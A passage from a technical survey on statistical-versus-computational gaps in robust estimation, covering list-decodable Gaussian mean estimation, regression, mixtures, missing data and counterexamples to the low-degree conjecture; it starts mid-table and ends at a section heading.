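| | Optimum, √(2L) | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at α = 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Error at α = 0.01 | 3.0 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Error at α = one in a million | 5.3 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 5.6 |
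| Error at α = one in a trillion | 7.4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 32 |
| Samples, n^(k/2) | | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

At α = 0.01, only k = 2 and k = 4 give errors above the optimum. An efficient algorithm would need about n² samples, or a million, to bring the error below 3.2 and so close to the optimum. At four bytes per coordinate, those samples would take up 4 gigabytes. At α = one in a million, the errors stay above the optimum up to k = 8, and an efficient algorithm would need about n⁴ samples to get close to it. That is a trillion samples, or 4 petabytes of data.

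Some of these samples would be needed even with unlimited computation. The average of m clean points has an error of about √(n/m), so even a learner who knew which points were clean would need 109 of them to reach an error of 3.0. At α = 0.01, that takes about 11,000 samples in total, and the table's million is about 90 times as many. When α is one in a million, the same learner needs 36 clean points for an error of 5.3, or 36 million samples, and the table's trillion is about 28,000 times as many. The entries for k = 2 and k = 4 at this α are below this minimum. A million samples would contain only one clean point on average.

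The gap is therefore modest when 1 per cent of the data is clean and severe only when the clean fraction is much smaller. It also widens with the dimension. For n = one million, the two ratios are about 92,000 and 28 trillion.

These ratios compare the lower bound with an ideal learner, not with a known method. The covering argument uses about n/α³ samples. For n = 1,000, that is a billion samples at α = 0.01 and 10²¹ at α = 10⁻⁶, both more than the entries in the table. The bounds therefore do not rule out a fast algorithm at this dimension that uses no more data than the covering argument. For both values of α, the lower bound exceeds n/α³ only once n reaches about a million.

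The theorems also concern large n. The 2017 theorem requires n to be above at least k⁶, which is 4,096 for k = 4 and 262,144 for k = 8. The bound for polynomial threshold functions would halve the exponents in the last row.

Constants matter most when α is close to one half. With a tenth of the data clean (α = 0.1), these results do not show that efficient methods do any worse than inefficient ones. The table gives an error of 3.2 for k = 2 and an optimum of 2.1, but the instance gives no evidence that 2.1 is hard to reach. The exact limit for two matched moments, (1 − α)/√α, is 2.8, and the polynomial recipe reaches only 0.59. Even at 2.8, the reduction to testing needs a list-decoder with error at most 1.4. The covering argument also has large constants, and its guarantee is an error of 5.6.

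### Smaller errors from longer lists

The optimal error assumes a list whose length is polynomial in 1/α. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues determined how long the list must be for any smaller error ε. The answer is

exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²)),

where Θ means that upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor, here in the exponent. The length does not depend on the dimension. At ε = √L it is a power of 1/α, in agreement with the earlier result.

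The lower bound reuses the earlier construction of overlapping Gaussians inside one distribution D. If their means are at distance r from the origin, D can contain about exp(L²/(2r²)) of them. Taking r proportional to ε gives the formula.

For the upper bound, suppose that D could contain any of ℓ Gaussians as its clean part, with means at least ε apart. Assign each point of space to the nearest mean, and let qᵢ be the probability that a sample from the i-th Gaussian falls in the region of the i-th mean. Under D, that region has probability at least αqᵢ. The regions do not overlap, so the qᵢ add up to at most 1/α.

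Chen and colleagues then show that a long list would make this sum too large. They first use the older result to restrict attention to means within about √L of the origin. Let pᵢ be the probability that, for a standard Gaussian vector x, the i-th mean has the largest inner product with x. These probabilities add up to 1. If the i-th region is shifted so that its mean lies at the origin, it contains every point within ε/2 of the set that defines pᵢ. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says how much probability a set must gain when it expands by a given distance. Up to a power of α, it gives

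qᵢ ≥ pᵢ·exp(cε√log(1/pᵢ))

for a constant c. If all the pᵢ equal 1/ℓ, the sum of the qᵢ is at least exp(cε√log ℓ), again up to a power of α. This can stay below 1/α only if log ℓ is at most of order L²/ε². The general case needs a further argument that the pᵢ cannot be concentrated on a few means.

The lists grow quickly as ε falls. If a quarter of the data is clean and we ignore the constant in the exponent, a list has about 2,200 candidates at ε = 0.5 and about 10⁸³ at ε = 0.1.

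Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that starts with the 2022 filter, which supplies about 1/α rough candidates for the mean. Around each candidate, it uses high-order moments to find a subspace that nearly contains the true mean and whose dimension does not depend on n. It then searches a fine grid in that subspace. At each grid point, a convex program checks whether some weighting of the data, with total weight αN, has nearly Gaussian moments around that point.

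The number of samples is

n^(O(L²/ε²)) + exp(exp(O(L²/ε²))),

and the running time has the same form, with extra logarithmic factors in the inner exponent of the second term. For fixed α and ε this is polynomial in n, and the authors point out that it allows an error of 0.01 in polynomial time. The second term is enormous, however. With a quarter of the data clean and ε = 0.5, it is already about 10⁹⁴⁷ if the constants are set to 1.

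A longer list therefore improves the accuracy but does not reduce the samples and time needed to reach the optimal error. The SQ lower bounds hold for any list shorter than exponential in n, which includes all of these lists once n is large enough.

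## How the gap changes with the task and the adversary

The lower bounds so far concern one task, estimating a Gaussian mean, against an adversary that can place most of the points anywhere. With another task or a more restricted adversary, the gap can vanish or become much wider. Its size usually depends on how many moments the adversary can still match.

### Clean data with bounded covariance

If the learner knows only that the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, the optimal error is of order α^(−1/2). The following dataset shows why it cannot be smaller. Let every coordinate of every point independently be 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. For any coordinate i, the points whose i-th coordinate is 10 make up 1 per cent of the data. These could be the clean points, since their variance is 0 along coordinate i and 0.99 along the others. Their mean is 10 in coordinate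 i and 0.1 elsewhere. The means for any two coordinates are 14 apart, so a list of fewer than n guesses misses at least one of the n means by 7 or more.

Fast algorithms already reach this limit. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* describes one that needs only order n/α samples, the fewest that any method can use. It uses roughly the top 1/α eigenvectors of the covariance matrix together and reduces the weight of points that are extreme along them. Once only a few directions of large variance remain, the weighted average is accurate in all the others, and a crude clustering step finds candidates for the mean within the small subspace spanned by those few. The running time is about Nn/α unless α is very small. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, reduced this to N^(1+c)·n for any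 fixed c > 0, compared with the Nn steps needed just to read the data, but their method increases the error by a factor of log(1/α).

The gap for Gaussian data comes from trying to exploit their higher moments. If the clean data have a bounded k-th moment for some even k above 2, the optimal error falls to order α^(−1/k), according to *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering*. However, the known efficient methods need n^(O(k)) samples to approach that error.

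### Sparse means

Suppose the clean data is Gaussian again, with a mean that has at most s nonzero coordinates. The adversary's hidden direction v is then also sparse, with nonzero coordinates of about 1/√s. With k matched moments, an informative entry of the order-(k+1) moment tensor has a signal of about s^(−(k+1)/2), instead of n^(−(k+1)/2). A learner can therefore check the entries one at a time with about s^(k+1) samples, times a factor of order log n because there are so many entries. For s = 100, k = 2 and n = 1,000,000, s^(k+1) is a million, while the bound of n^(3/2) for ordinary means is a billion.

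For sparse means, the algorithm in *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* needs (s·log n)^(O(k))/α samples, where k is again of order log(1/α) for the optimal error. The same paper adapts the statistical query (SQ) bound. For fixed α, an SQ algorithm must use a query of tolerance s^(−Ω(k)) unless it makes at least n^(s^Ω(1)) queries or returns that many candidates. A similar bound holds for low-degree polynomials. The base of the power is now the sparsity s instead of the dimension n, but the exponent still grows as α shrinks. The saving is mostly in samples, since the algorithm's running time still contains a factor n^(O(k)).

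### True mixtures of Gaussians

Suppose next that there is no adversary and the data come from K Gaussian clusters of similar size with identity covariance. A list-decoder with α = 1/K must return a candidate near every centre, because any cluster could be the clean one. Diakonikolas and colleagues use these candidates to cluster the data. Clustering is therefore essentially no harder than list-decoding, and it is in fact easier.

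In principle, the clusters are recoverable once their centres are at least order √log K apart. *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time* (Li and Liu, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers them from polynomially many samples if the separation is at least (log K)^(1/2+c), for any fixed c > 0. Earlier polynomial-time methods needed the separation to grow as a power of K.

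This does not contradict the lower bound for list-decoding, because the hard instance is not a mixture of this kind. In the example with α = 0.01 and μ = 5, the adversary's points had variance 0.745 along v, whereas a cluster with identity covariance has variance 1 in every direction. Any spread among the centres adds to that variance, so a mixture whose centres differ along v has total variance above 1 in that direction and cannot match even the first two moments of the standard Gaussian.

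The same is true of higher moments. If cluster i has weight wᵢ and centre μᵢ, the average of the Hermite polynomial He_t(v·x) over the mixture is

Σ wᵢ(v·μᵢ)^t.

For even t, no term is negative, so the clusters cannot cancel one another. But an adversary can cancel them with points more tightly bunched than a Gaussian.

Li and Liu use the n-dimensional version of this identity. Like the 2022 list-decoding algorithm, theirs works with differences of pairs of data points. The average Hermite tensor of degree t is then a sum with one simple term per centre. They need a degree of order log K/log log K, at which writing out the full tensor would take quasi-polynomial time. Their algorithm avoids writing it out by finding only the space that the terms span, which has at most one dimension per centre. It does this one degree at a time, using the result for degree t − 1 to find the space for degree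 t.

Restricting the shape of the outliers' distribution also helps when there is an adversary. In the mean-shift model, each outlier is a Gaussian sample with identity covariance around a centre the adversary chooses, so the adversary cannot bunch its points tightly. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for a minority of such outliers, which estimates the mean to any desired accuracy with a nearly optimal number of samples.

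These results depend on knowing the covariance of the clusters. If the clusters can be thin along a hidden direction, their mixture can resemble a Gaussian much more closely. The 2017 SQ paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a lower bound of n^(Ω(K)) for learning mixtures with arbitrary covariances, even when the clusters hardly overlap and order K·log n samples suffice in principle. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Bounded Covariance GMMs* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) considers clusters that share one unknown covariance matrix, with variance at most 1 in every direction. At separation K^c, SQ algorithms have complexity at least n^(Ω(1/c)), close to the (nK)^(O(1/c)) of known algorithms.

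Even with identity covariance, a smaller gap in the number of samples may remain. According to Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension*, the number of samples Li and Liu's method needs is at least nK raised to a large, unspecified power. They study the case where K is much larger than n, which gives enough centres to spread them evenly over all directions, so that no direction stands out in the covariance matrix.

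The hard instance has 2K clusters, where K = (n + 1)^m for a fixed whole number m, and every coordinate of the data is 1 or −1. The centres come from an error-correcting code, and the first 2m + 1 moment tensors of the data are exactly those of independent fair coin flips. When the separation is a power of log K, low-degree polynomials need about K²n^(3/2) samples, up to logarithmic factors. The previous lower bound was nK², and about nK samples are enough in principle. For n = 1,023 and m = 2, K is about a million, nK is about a billion, and K²n^(3/2) is 3.6 × 10¹⁶. A reduction extends the result to Gaussian mixtures with slightly smaller separation. The new bound is polynomial in n and K, so it is compatible with Li and Liu's polynomial-time algorithm.

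### Linear regression

Linear regression with an adversarial majority has a much wider gap than mean estimation. In each clean pair (x, y), x is a standard Gaussian vector and y = β·x + η, where β is the unknown coefficient vector and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The adversary supplies a fraction 1 − α of the pairs, and the learner returns a list of candidates for β.

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in principle, order n/α³ samples are enough to produce order 1/α candidates with an error of order (σ/α)√log(1/α). The proof is a covering argument like the one for means. The factor 1/α appears in the error because wrong candidates can fit many clean points by chance. If β′ is at distance γ from β, then β′·x comes within about σ of the label for roughly a fraction σ/γ of the clean points.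 The supporting sets of two candidates are nearly disjoint only if this fraction is well below α, which requires γ to be well above σ/α. The error is still small if the noise is small enough. With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.0001, for example, the formula gives 0.02, ignoring constants.

The main theorem concerns β of length at most 1 and σ ≤ α. Any SQ algorithm that returns a list with a candidate within 1/4 of β must use a query with tolerance at most n^(−Ω(1/√α))/σ, unless its number of queries or its list length is exponential in a power of n.

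The exponent is of order 1/√α, compared with log(1/α)/log log(1/α) for means. If we ignore constants and set α to one in a million, the adversary can match about 1,000 moments, compared with 8.3 for means.

In the proof, the adversary hides v, the direction of β, separately for each label value. Let ρ be the length of β, and choose the scale so that ρ² + σ² = 1, which gives the clean labels variance 1. Among clean points with label y, the projection v·x is Gaussian with mean ρy and variance σ², and the perpendicular directions are standard Gaussian. The clean points with label y therefore form a narrow cluster around ρy along v, and the adversary must add points with the same label until the projection onto v matches many moments of N(0, 1).

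Large labels are a problem because they put the clean cluster far from the origin, where the adversary needs many more points to hide it. The adversary has only a fraction 1 − α of the data to spend. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore spread the labels of the whole dataset much more widely than the clean ones, as N(0, 1/α). The clean share of the points with label y is then

√α · exp(−y²(1 − α)/2).

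At α = 0.01, 1 per cent of the whole dataset is clean, but the clean share is 10 per cent among examples with labels near 0 and about 0.1 per cent among those with labels near 3.

The next step is to shrink each clean cluster to a single point at y, with weight w equal to the clean share. Suppose that some distribution contains this point and matches the first 2m moments of a standard Gaussian Z. For every polynomial p of degree at most 2m that is never negative,

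w·p(y) ≤ E[p(Z)],

because the average of p under the distribution is at least w·p(y), and the matched moments make it equal to E[p(Z)]. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a converse using the duality of linear programming. If the inequality holds for all polynomials of degree up to 2m that are non-negative on an interval [−B, B], the adversary can complete the distribution with at most 2m + 1 points in that interval. A B of order √m is enough.

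The inequality also explains why regression is much harder. In mean estimation, choosing p(x) = xᵏ gives the earlier limit on μ from even moments. The clean mean had to lie at least √log(1/α) from the origin for the bound to be meaningful, and xᵏ is very large there, so few moments could match. In regression, the clean points with a typical label have projections of order 1. There, a non-negative polynomial can exceed its Gaussian average only by a factor that grows like a power of its degree, so the adversary can match moments up to order 1/√α. The lower bound is still meaningful because the optimal error can be far below 1.

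Finally, the proof multiplies all the projections by ρ and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². This turns the point at y back into the clean cluster and leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, so the moments still match. The noise also keeps the chi-squared distance finite. The earlier correlation argument, averaged over y, then gives the theorem.

Known algorithms take much longer than the lower bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues list algorithms whose sample size is n to a power of order 1/α⁴ and whose running time is n to a power of order 1/α⁸. At α = 0.1, ignoring constants, the exponent is 3.2 in the lower bound and 100 million in the running time. When α is fixed, both the lower bound and the running time are polynomial in n. But if α = 1/log n, the exponent in the lower bound is of order √log n, compared with about log log n for means.

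As with mean estimation, learning is easier when the data come from a true mixture. The paper cites an algorithm for mixtures of K well-separated linear regressions, with complexity quasi-polynomial in K. The SQ bound implies that no reduction to list-decoding can match this complexity.

### Data that arrive in batches

Many datasets come from sources, such as the users of a film recommendation site, that each supply several points. In the batch model, a fraction α of the sources are reliable and the adversary controls every point from the others. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues show in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) that even fairly small batches remove most of the difficulty of regression.

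Let b be the batch size. The average of y·x over a clean batch estimates β, with a standard deviation of about |β|/√b in any direction if the noise is small. Regression thus becomes list-decodable mean estimation with one point per batch. A method that uses only the covariance matrix has error of order |β|/√(bα), which improves on guessing zero only if b is well above 1/α. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm also required this. Using moments of order j relaxes the condition to b of order j²·α^(−6/j). For any fixed δ > 0, batches of order α^(−δ) are therefore enough for a polynomial-time algorithm, and the final error is of order σ·α^(−δ/2)/√b.

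The algorithm subtracts each candidate's predictions from the labels and repeats the procedure on the residuals, halving the remaining error each round. Without pruning, the list would grow by a factor of about 1/α per round, so the algorithm keeps a candidate only if it fits some α fraction of the batches better than every distant candidate does. This brings the list back to order 1/α.

The batch size improves on 1/α only when α is very small. At α = 0.01, the smallest value of j²·α^(−6/j) is about 1,400, which is larger than 1/α = 100. At α = 10⁻⁶, the smallest value is about 13,000, compared with 1/α = 1,000,000, but reaching it requires moments of order about 41. In general, the smallest batch size is of order log²(1/α), and the running time at that size is quasi-polynomial.

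Batches much smaller than log(1/α) probably do not help enough. If a fraction α^(1/b) of single points is clean, a random batch of b points is entirely clean with probability α, so an algorithm for batches would also solve the single-point problem. When b is a tenth of log(1/α), the clean fraction of single points is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, and the SQ bound for regression applies with an exponent of order 150.

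### Adversaries that can only hide or shift data

In all these problems except true mixtures, the adversary was strong enough to force the learner to output a list or accept a constant error. Some weaker adversaries allow a single estimate of any desired accuracy even when they affect most of the data, but a computational gap can remain.

*Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies labels of the form y = β·x + z, where x has n dimensions and the error z is independent of x and exactly zero with probability α. In principle, order n/α samples determine β exactly, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need order n/α². The paper proves that an SQ algorithm needs either a superpolynomial number of queries or a query that takes about √n/α² samples to simulate, up to logarithmic factors. The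 hard error distribution is a Gaussian restricted to a grid with spacing of order α, which is zero with the required probability and has almost the same low moments as an ordinary Gaussian. The lower bound exceeds n/α only when α is below about 1/√n, which is 1 per cent when n is 10,000. The paper conjectures that efficient algorithms need order n/α² samples.

Under realizable contamination, the adversary can only delete data. Each point x goes missing with a probability that may depend on x but is at most q. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) shows that for fixed q, estimating the mean of an n-dimensional Gaussian to error δ takes roughly n·exp(1/δ²) samples with unlimited computation. Efficient algorithms appear to need about n^(1/δ²) samples. The evidence for this covers SQ algorithms, low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares programs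 and polynomial threshold functions. For small q, a sum-of-squares algorithm nearly matches this bound.

The adversary again works by matching moments. The densities of N(δ, 1) and N(0, 1) have the ratio exp(δx − δ²/2), which stays within a factor of about 1/(1 − q) of 1 as long as |x| is at most

B = log(1/(1 − q))/δ.

Within this range, the adversary can delete points so that the remaining data from N(δ, 1) look exactly like N(0, 1). *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* shows that the leftover differences in the first few moments are tiny, because so little of a Gaussian lies beyond B. A small polynomial correction on [−1, 1] removes them, as in the construction for list-decoding. The number of matched moments is of order B²/log B, which depends on the target accuracy and grows without limit as δ shrinks.

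The algorithm in the same paper works for any q below 1. If more than half of the points may be missing, existing robust estimators fail, so the algorithm starts with a list-decoder, which returns a list of candidate means. Since deletion leaves only one possible mean, a tournament among the candidates can pick a good one. The algorithm refines this rough estimate by finding a small subspace of directions with large moments and searching it exhaustively. Its sample size is n to a power of order B², close to the lower bound, but its running time has an additional factor doubly exponential in about B².

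For linear regression, an adversary that deletes data creates almost no gap. Verchand and colleagues show that, for small q and a fixed noise level, minimising a simple convex function achieves an error within a log log factor of the optimum in polynomial time. Regression is thus much easier than mean estimation under deletions, although it was much harder with an adversarial majority.

### When the corrupted points are a minority

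If the adversary controls a small fraction ε of the data, order n/ε² samples are enough for a single estimate with error of order ε. A polynomial-time algorithm known in 2017 achieved error ε√log(1/ε). In their SQ paper of that year, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that reaching error of order ε requires complexity at least n^(Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε))), and gave an algorithm that reaches it with complexity n^(O(√log(1/ε))), up to factors that depend on ε. This gap is superpolynomial when ε shrinks with n, like the one for list-decoding, but it changes the accuracy by only a factor of √log(1/ε).

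The bound applies to an adversary that both deletes clean points and adds its own. If the adversary can only add points, a polynomial-time algorithm reaches error of order ε. The exact limit for two matched moments shows why. With a clean fraction of 1 − ε in place of α, the limit (1 − α)/√α becomes

ε/√(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.01, an adversary that only adds points can shift the mean by at most 0.01 without the covariance matrix revealing it, so the first two moments are enough to achieve the optimal order of error. Deleting points from a tail reduces the variance, which lets the adversary hide a larger shift. Removing the top 1 per cent of a Gaussian moves its mean by 0.027. In list decoding, by contrast, the gap remains even if the adversary only adds points, because the hard instance uses only additions.

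Two other problems in which the adversary controls a minority of the data have a gap even when the adversary only adds points. On the order of n samples suffice in principle to estimate a covariance matrix to within a factor of two in every direction, but SQ algorithms need nearly n². For estimating a mean with s nonzero coordinates, on the order of s·log n samples suffice in principle, but SQ algorithms need nearly s².

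The table compares the problems, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Task | Possible in principle | Known efficient algorithms | Evidence for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, adversarial majority | Error √log(1/α) from n/α³ samples | Same error from n^(O(log(1/α))) samples | SQ, low-degree, sum-of-squares, threshold functions |
| Mean with bounded covariance, adversarial majority | Error α^(−1/2) from n/α samples | Same error in nearly linear time | No gap |
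| Gaussian mean with s nonzero coordinates, adversarial majority | Error √log(1/α) | Same error from (s·log n)^(O(log(1/α))) samples | SQ, low-degree |
| K Gaussian clusters, identity covariance | Separation √log K | Separation (log K)^(1/2+c) in polynomial time | Low-degree, for the number of samples when K is much larger than n |
| Linear regression, adversarial majority | Error σ/α from n/α³ samples | Error 1/4 in time n^(O(1/α⁸)) | SQ and low-degree, with exponent 1/√α |
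| Linear regression, errors independent of x | Exact answer from n/α samples | n/α² samples | SQ, √n/α² samples |
| Gaussian mean, missing data | Error δ from n·exp(1/δ²) samples | n^(O(1/δ²)) samples | SQ, low-degree, sum-of-squares, threshold functions |
| Linear regression, missing data | Error δ from a number of samples linear in n | Nearly the same | Almost no gap |
| Gaussian mean, minority ε corrupted | Error ε from n/ε² samples | Error ε√log(1/ε) in polynomial time | SQ, with exponent log^(1/4)(1/ε) |
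| Gaussian mean, minority ε added only | Error ε | Same error in polynomial time | No gap |

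## What these bounds say about all efficient algorithms

The theorems so far concern four restricted classes of algorithms: statistical query (SQ) algorithms, low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares programs and polynomial threshold functions. No theorem covers all polynomial-time algorithms.

Extending these results to every efficient list-decoder takes two steps. The first, which is the only one open to doubt, is to infer that no efficient algorithm can detect the hidden mean because these classes of algorithms cannot. The second is a proof that any efficient list-decoder with error below half the distance to the hidden mean would give an efficient test for detecting it.

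All four bounds come from the same matched moments, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Wein describes an easy problem on which such methods fail together. Each data point is an equation that gives whether the sum of three bits, chosen at random from n unknown bits, is even or odd. The task is to tell whether the equations have a common solution or random right-hand sides. Gaussian elimination needs only a few times n equations, while low-degree polynomials need about n^(3/2). With 10,000 bits, that is a few tens of thousands of equations compared with about a million. SQ algorithms and sum-of-squares programs fail in the same range as low-degree polynomials.

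Gaussian elimination fails if even a small fixed share of the equations is wrong, and researchers believe the noisy problem is hard with fewer than n^(3/2) equations. Wein suggests the threshold for robust algorithms may be the more meaningful one. The example shows why any general claim about hardness needs a condition on noise.

### The low-degree conjecture

Samuel Hopkins proposed such a claim in a 2018 doctoral thesis. Suppose that polynomials of degree up to (log n)^(1+c), for some constant c > 0, have only a bounded advantage in telling planted data (data generated under the alternative hypothesis) from the null. Hopkins conjectured that no polynomial-time test can then have an error probability that tends to zero, under three conditions:

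- Under the null hypothesis, all the observed variables are independent.
- Relabelling the underlying objects does not change the planted distribution. In the planted clique problem, for example, the objects are vertices, and every vertex is equally likely to be in the clique.
- The test has to work on planted data with a small amount of added noise. In the simplest version, someone replaces a fixed share of the entries, such as 1 per cent, with fresh draws from the null.

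The degree is slightly more than log n so that the polynomials include spectral algorithms. A stronger form of the conjecture also covers slower algorithms. Under this form, if polynomials of degree D fail, so do algorithms that run in time n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

*Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* proves one case of the conjecture. For lists of bits whose order carries no information, if low-degree polynomials have almost no advantage, then no algorithm, however slow, can detect the signal after noise is added. The results for Gaussian data are weaker. The paper rules out tests based on symmetric polynomials of degree up to about log n/log log n for vectors, and tests that count copies of a single small pattern of fixed size for matrices. The proof would have to handle patterns of size about log n to rule out spectral methods in the same way.

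### How the list-decoding instance fits the conditions

The papers on the conjecture mostly do not discuss list-decoding, so the comparisons with it below are inferences from the constructions unless attributed to a named author.

The null hypothesis for list-decoding satisfies the first condition, since all nN coordinates of the data are independent standard Gaussians. The planted data are also highly symmetric. Reordering the samples does not change their distribution, and neither does rotating the coordinates, because the hidden direction v is uniformly random.

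Hopkins's conjecture does not strictly cover datasets. It assumes data indexed by a single set of objects, whereas a dataset is a table with samples along one dimension and coordinates along the other. Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, note that a related model with Gaussian samples satisfies only a mild generalisation of the conjecture's symmetry condition.

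For Gaussian data, the natural way to add noise is to replace each sample x by

√(1 − δ)·x + √δ·y,

where y is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and δ is the noise level. If x comes from P_v, the result is still standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v. Along v, the clean points now have mean √(1 − δ)·μ and variance 1, and the whole distribution still matches the same k moments. The noisy data are therefore another list-decoding instance with the same clean fraction. At δ = 0.1, the noise only moves the clean mean from 5 to 4.74.

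The earlier example with α = 0.01, μ = 5 and two matched moments is a noisy instance. We can produce it by adding noise at level δ = 0.5 to an instance with μ = 7.07 and an adversary whose points have variance 0.49 along v. The noise lowers μ to 5 and raises the adversary's variance to 0.745. An algorithm for the example would therefore have to tolerate a lot of noise by the standards of the conjecture.

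### Lattice reduction

Some algorithms find hidden directions with far fewer samples than the low-degree bounds suggest, but only in data without noise. Suppose the projection of every data point onto the hidden direction v is exactly 1 or −1, with equal probability. This distribution matches the first three moments of the standard Gaussian, so low-degree polynomials need about n² samples in n dimensions. According to Wein, the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm needs only n + 1. In 100 dimensions, that is 101 samples instead of about 10,000.

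Any n + 1 points in n dimensions satisfy a linear relation

c₁x₁ + ⋯ + c₍ₙ₊₁₎x₍ₙ₊₁₎ = 0,

whose coefficients the algorithm can compute from the data. Taking the inner product with v gives

c₁s₁ + ⋯ + c₍ₙ₊₁₎s₍ₙ₊₁₎ = 0,

where each sᵢ is the projection of a data point, 1 or −1. The unknown signs are thus a solution of a known equation in small whole numbers. Finding such solutions is a lattice problem, and LLL can solve it when it knows the coefficients to very high precision. Once it has the signs, v follows from ordinary linear equations.

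Tiny errors make this method fail. In 100 dimensions there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sign patterns. If the projections differ from 1 and −1 by about 10⁻²⁰, about 20 billion wrong patterns satisfy the equation as well as the right one.

In the list-decoding instance, the clean points have standard deviation 1 along v, and the adversary's points also have a smooth density. The projections of these points onto v are not close to any short list of values, so LLL has no whole-number equation to solve.

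### Hidden error-correcting codes

More serious counterexamples still work when the data is noisy. They use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some symbols have changed. In many codes, any small set of symbols from a random codeword looks like pure noise. A low-degree polynomial combines only a few symbols at a time, so it cannot distinguish the codeword from noise, but a decoder that uses all the symbols can.

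Holmgren and Wein gave two examples of this kind. The first uses a Reed–Solomon code, which consists of the values of a random polynomial over a finite field. If the polynomial has degree d, any d + 1 of its values are independent and uniform, yet a decoder can recover the polynomial from the full list even if some values are wrong. Each observation is a real number whose digits contain one value and its position in the list. The decoder therefore still works when the observations are shuffled, and the example satisfies the symmetry condition.

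This refuted the conjecture for real-valued data, because Hopkins's noise replaced some numbers and left every digit of the others unchanged. Holmgren and Wein proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to every number instead, which destroys the message in the digits. The list-decoding instance tolerates this stricter kind of noise.

Their second example shows that the conjecture would be false without its symmetry condition. It uses an n-bit code in which any set of nearly n/30 bits of a random codeword looks like fair coin flips, yet a fast decoder can correct errors in about n/60 positions. The decoder needs the position of each bit, so the example works only without the random relabelling.

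*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a construction that satisfies all three conditions. Suppose the data are a symmetric table of bits with a million rows and columns. The construction uses 40 rows and half of the columns. In each of these columns, 20 of the 40 bits encode a random point of a finite field, and the other 20 encode the value of a secret polynomial at that point. All other entries are random, and a relabelling hides the special rows. If noise replaces 1 per cent of the entries, about two-thirds of the special columns keep all 40 bits.

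If the algorithm knew the rows and their order, it could run a list-decoder for Reed–Solomon codes, which returns every polynomial that fits enough of the points. It does not know them, so it tries every possibility. The million-row table has about 10²⁴⁰ possibilities, but in general the number is n^(O(log n)), which is only quasi-polynomial. Low-degree polynomials have no advantage here until their degree is nearly n, so under the stronger form of the conjecture, every algorithm would have needed almost exponential time.

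That result did not refute the polynomial-time form for data with a single set of objects. For three-way tables with two very short sides, however, the algorithm can quickly try every ordering of the short sides, and Buhai and colleagues obtained a polynomial-time counterexample. The counterexample satisfies the natural version of the symmetry condition for rectangular data, the version list-decoding would need.

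Mao (2026) then refuted the polynomial-time form in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. The planted data are a graph on n vertices. Each vertex receives a secret string of order log n bits, which a fixed set of polynomials modulo 2, each of degree at most r, turns into a longer vector of bits. A random bilinear rule combines the vectors of two vertices into one bit, which determines whether they are connected. No small group of the vectors is linearly dependent, so any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges behaves exactly like independent coin flips. When r ≥ 3, this number exceeds the degree in the conjecture.

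Mao's test picks on the order of log n vertices as anchors and about √n other vertices. For each of the other vertices, it records one bit per anchor, showing whether the two are connected, and multiplies these bits together in groups of up to s, where s is also of order log n. The results form one long column of bits for each vertex. In planted data, every entry of a column is a polynomial of degree at most rs in the vertex's secret string. There are few linearly independent polynomials of this kind, so the columns are linearly dependent, whereas in a random graph they are almost always independent. Gaussian elimination can tell the two cases apart, and the test takes no longer than reading the graph, up to a constant factor.

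Gaussian elimination still works despite the noise here because each column depends on only on the order of log n edges. At a low enough noise rate, enough columns remain intact to make the matrix lose rank. Mao also converts the example to Gaussian data by storing each bit in the sign of a Gaussian number, and this version works with Gaussian noise on every entry.

*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) presents another code-based problem, a noisy version of the even-or-odd equations. A polynomial-time algorithm solves it in cases where low-degree predictions suggest exponential hardness, but the problem does not satisfy the symmetry condition.

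Noise, symmetry and a simple null therefore do not guarantee hardness, and they alone cannot show that the list-decoding instance is hard. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that an algorithm can still detect after noise is added. Nobody has yet found a natural condition that does this.

The list-decoding instance has no obvious place for such structure. Once v is fixed, the samples are independent, and each differs from a Gaussian vector only in the distribution of its component along v. In the code-based examples, a secret message connects many entries. An unknown rotation of the data would scramble a message stored in the signs of individual entries, but it leaves the distribution of the list-decoding data unchanged. None of these noise-tolerant counterexamples combines an independent Gaussian null with symmetry under all rotations. These differences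 are a reason to trust the bound for list-decoding more than the general conjecture, but they do not prove that no other efficient method exists.

### Counterexamples with a different null distribution

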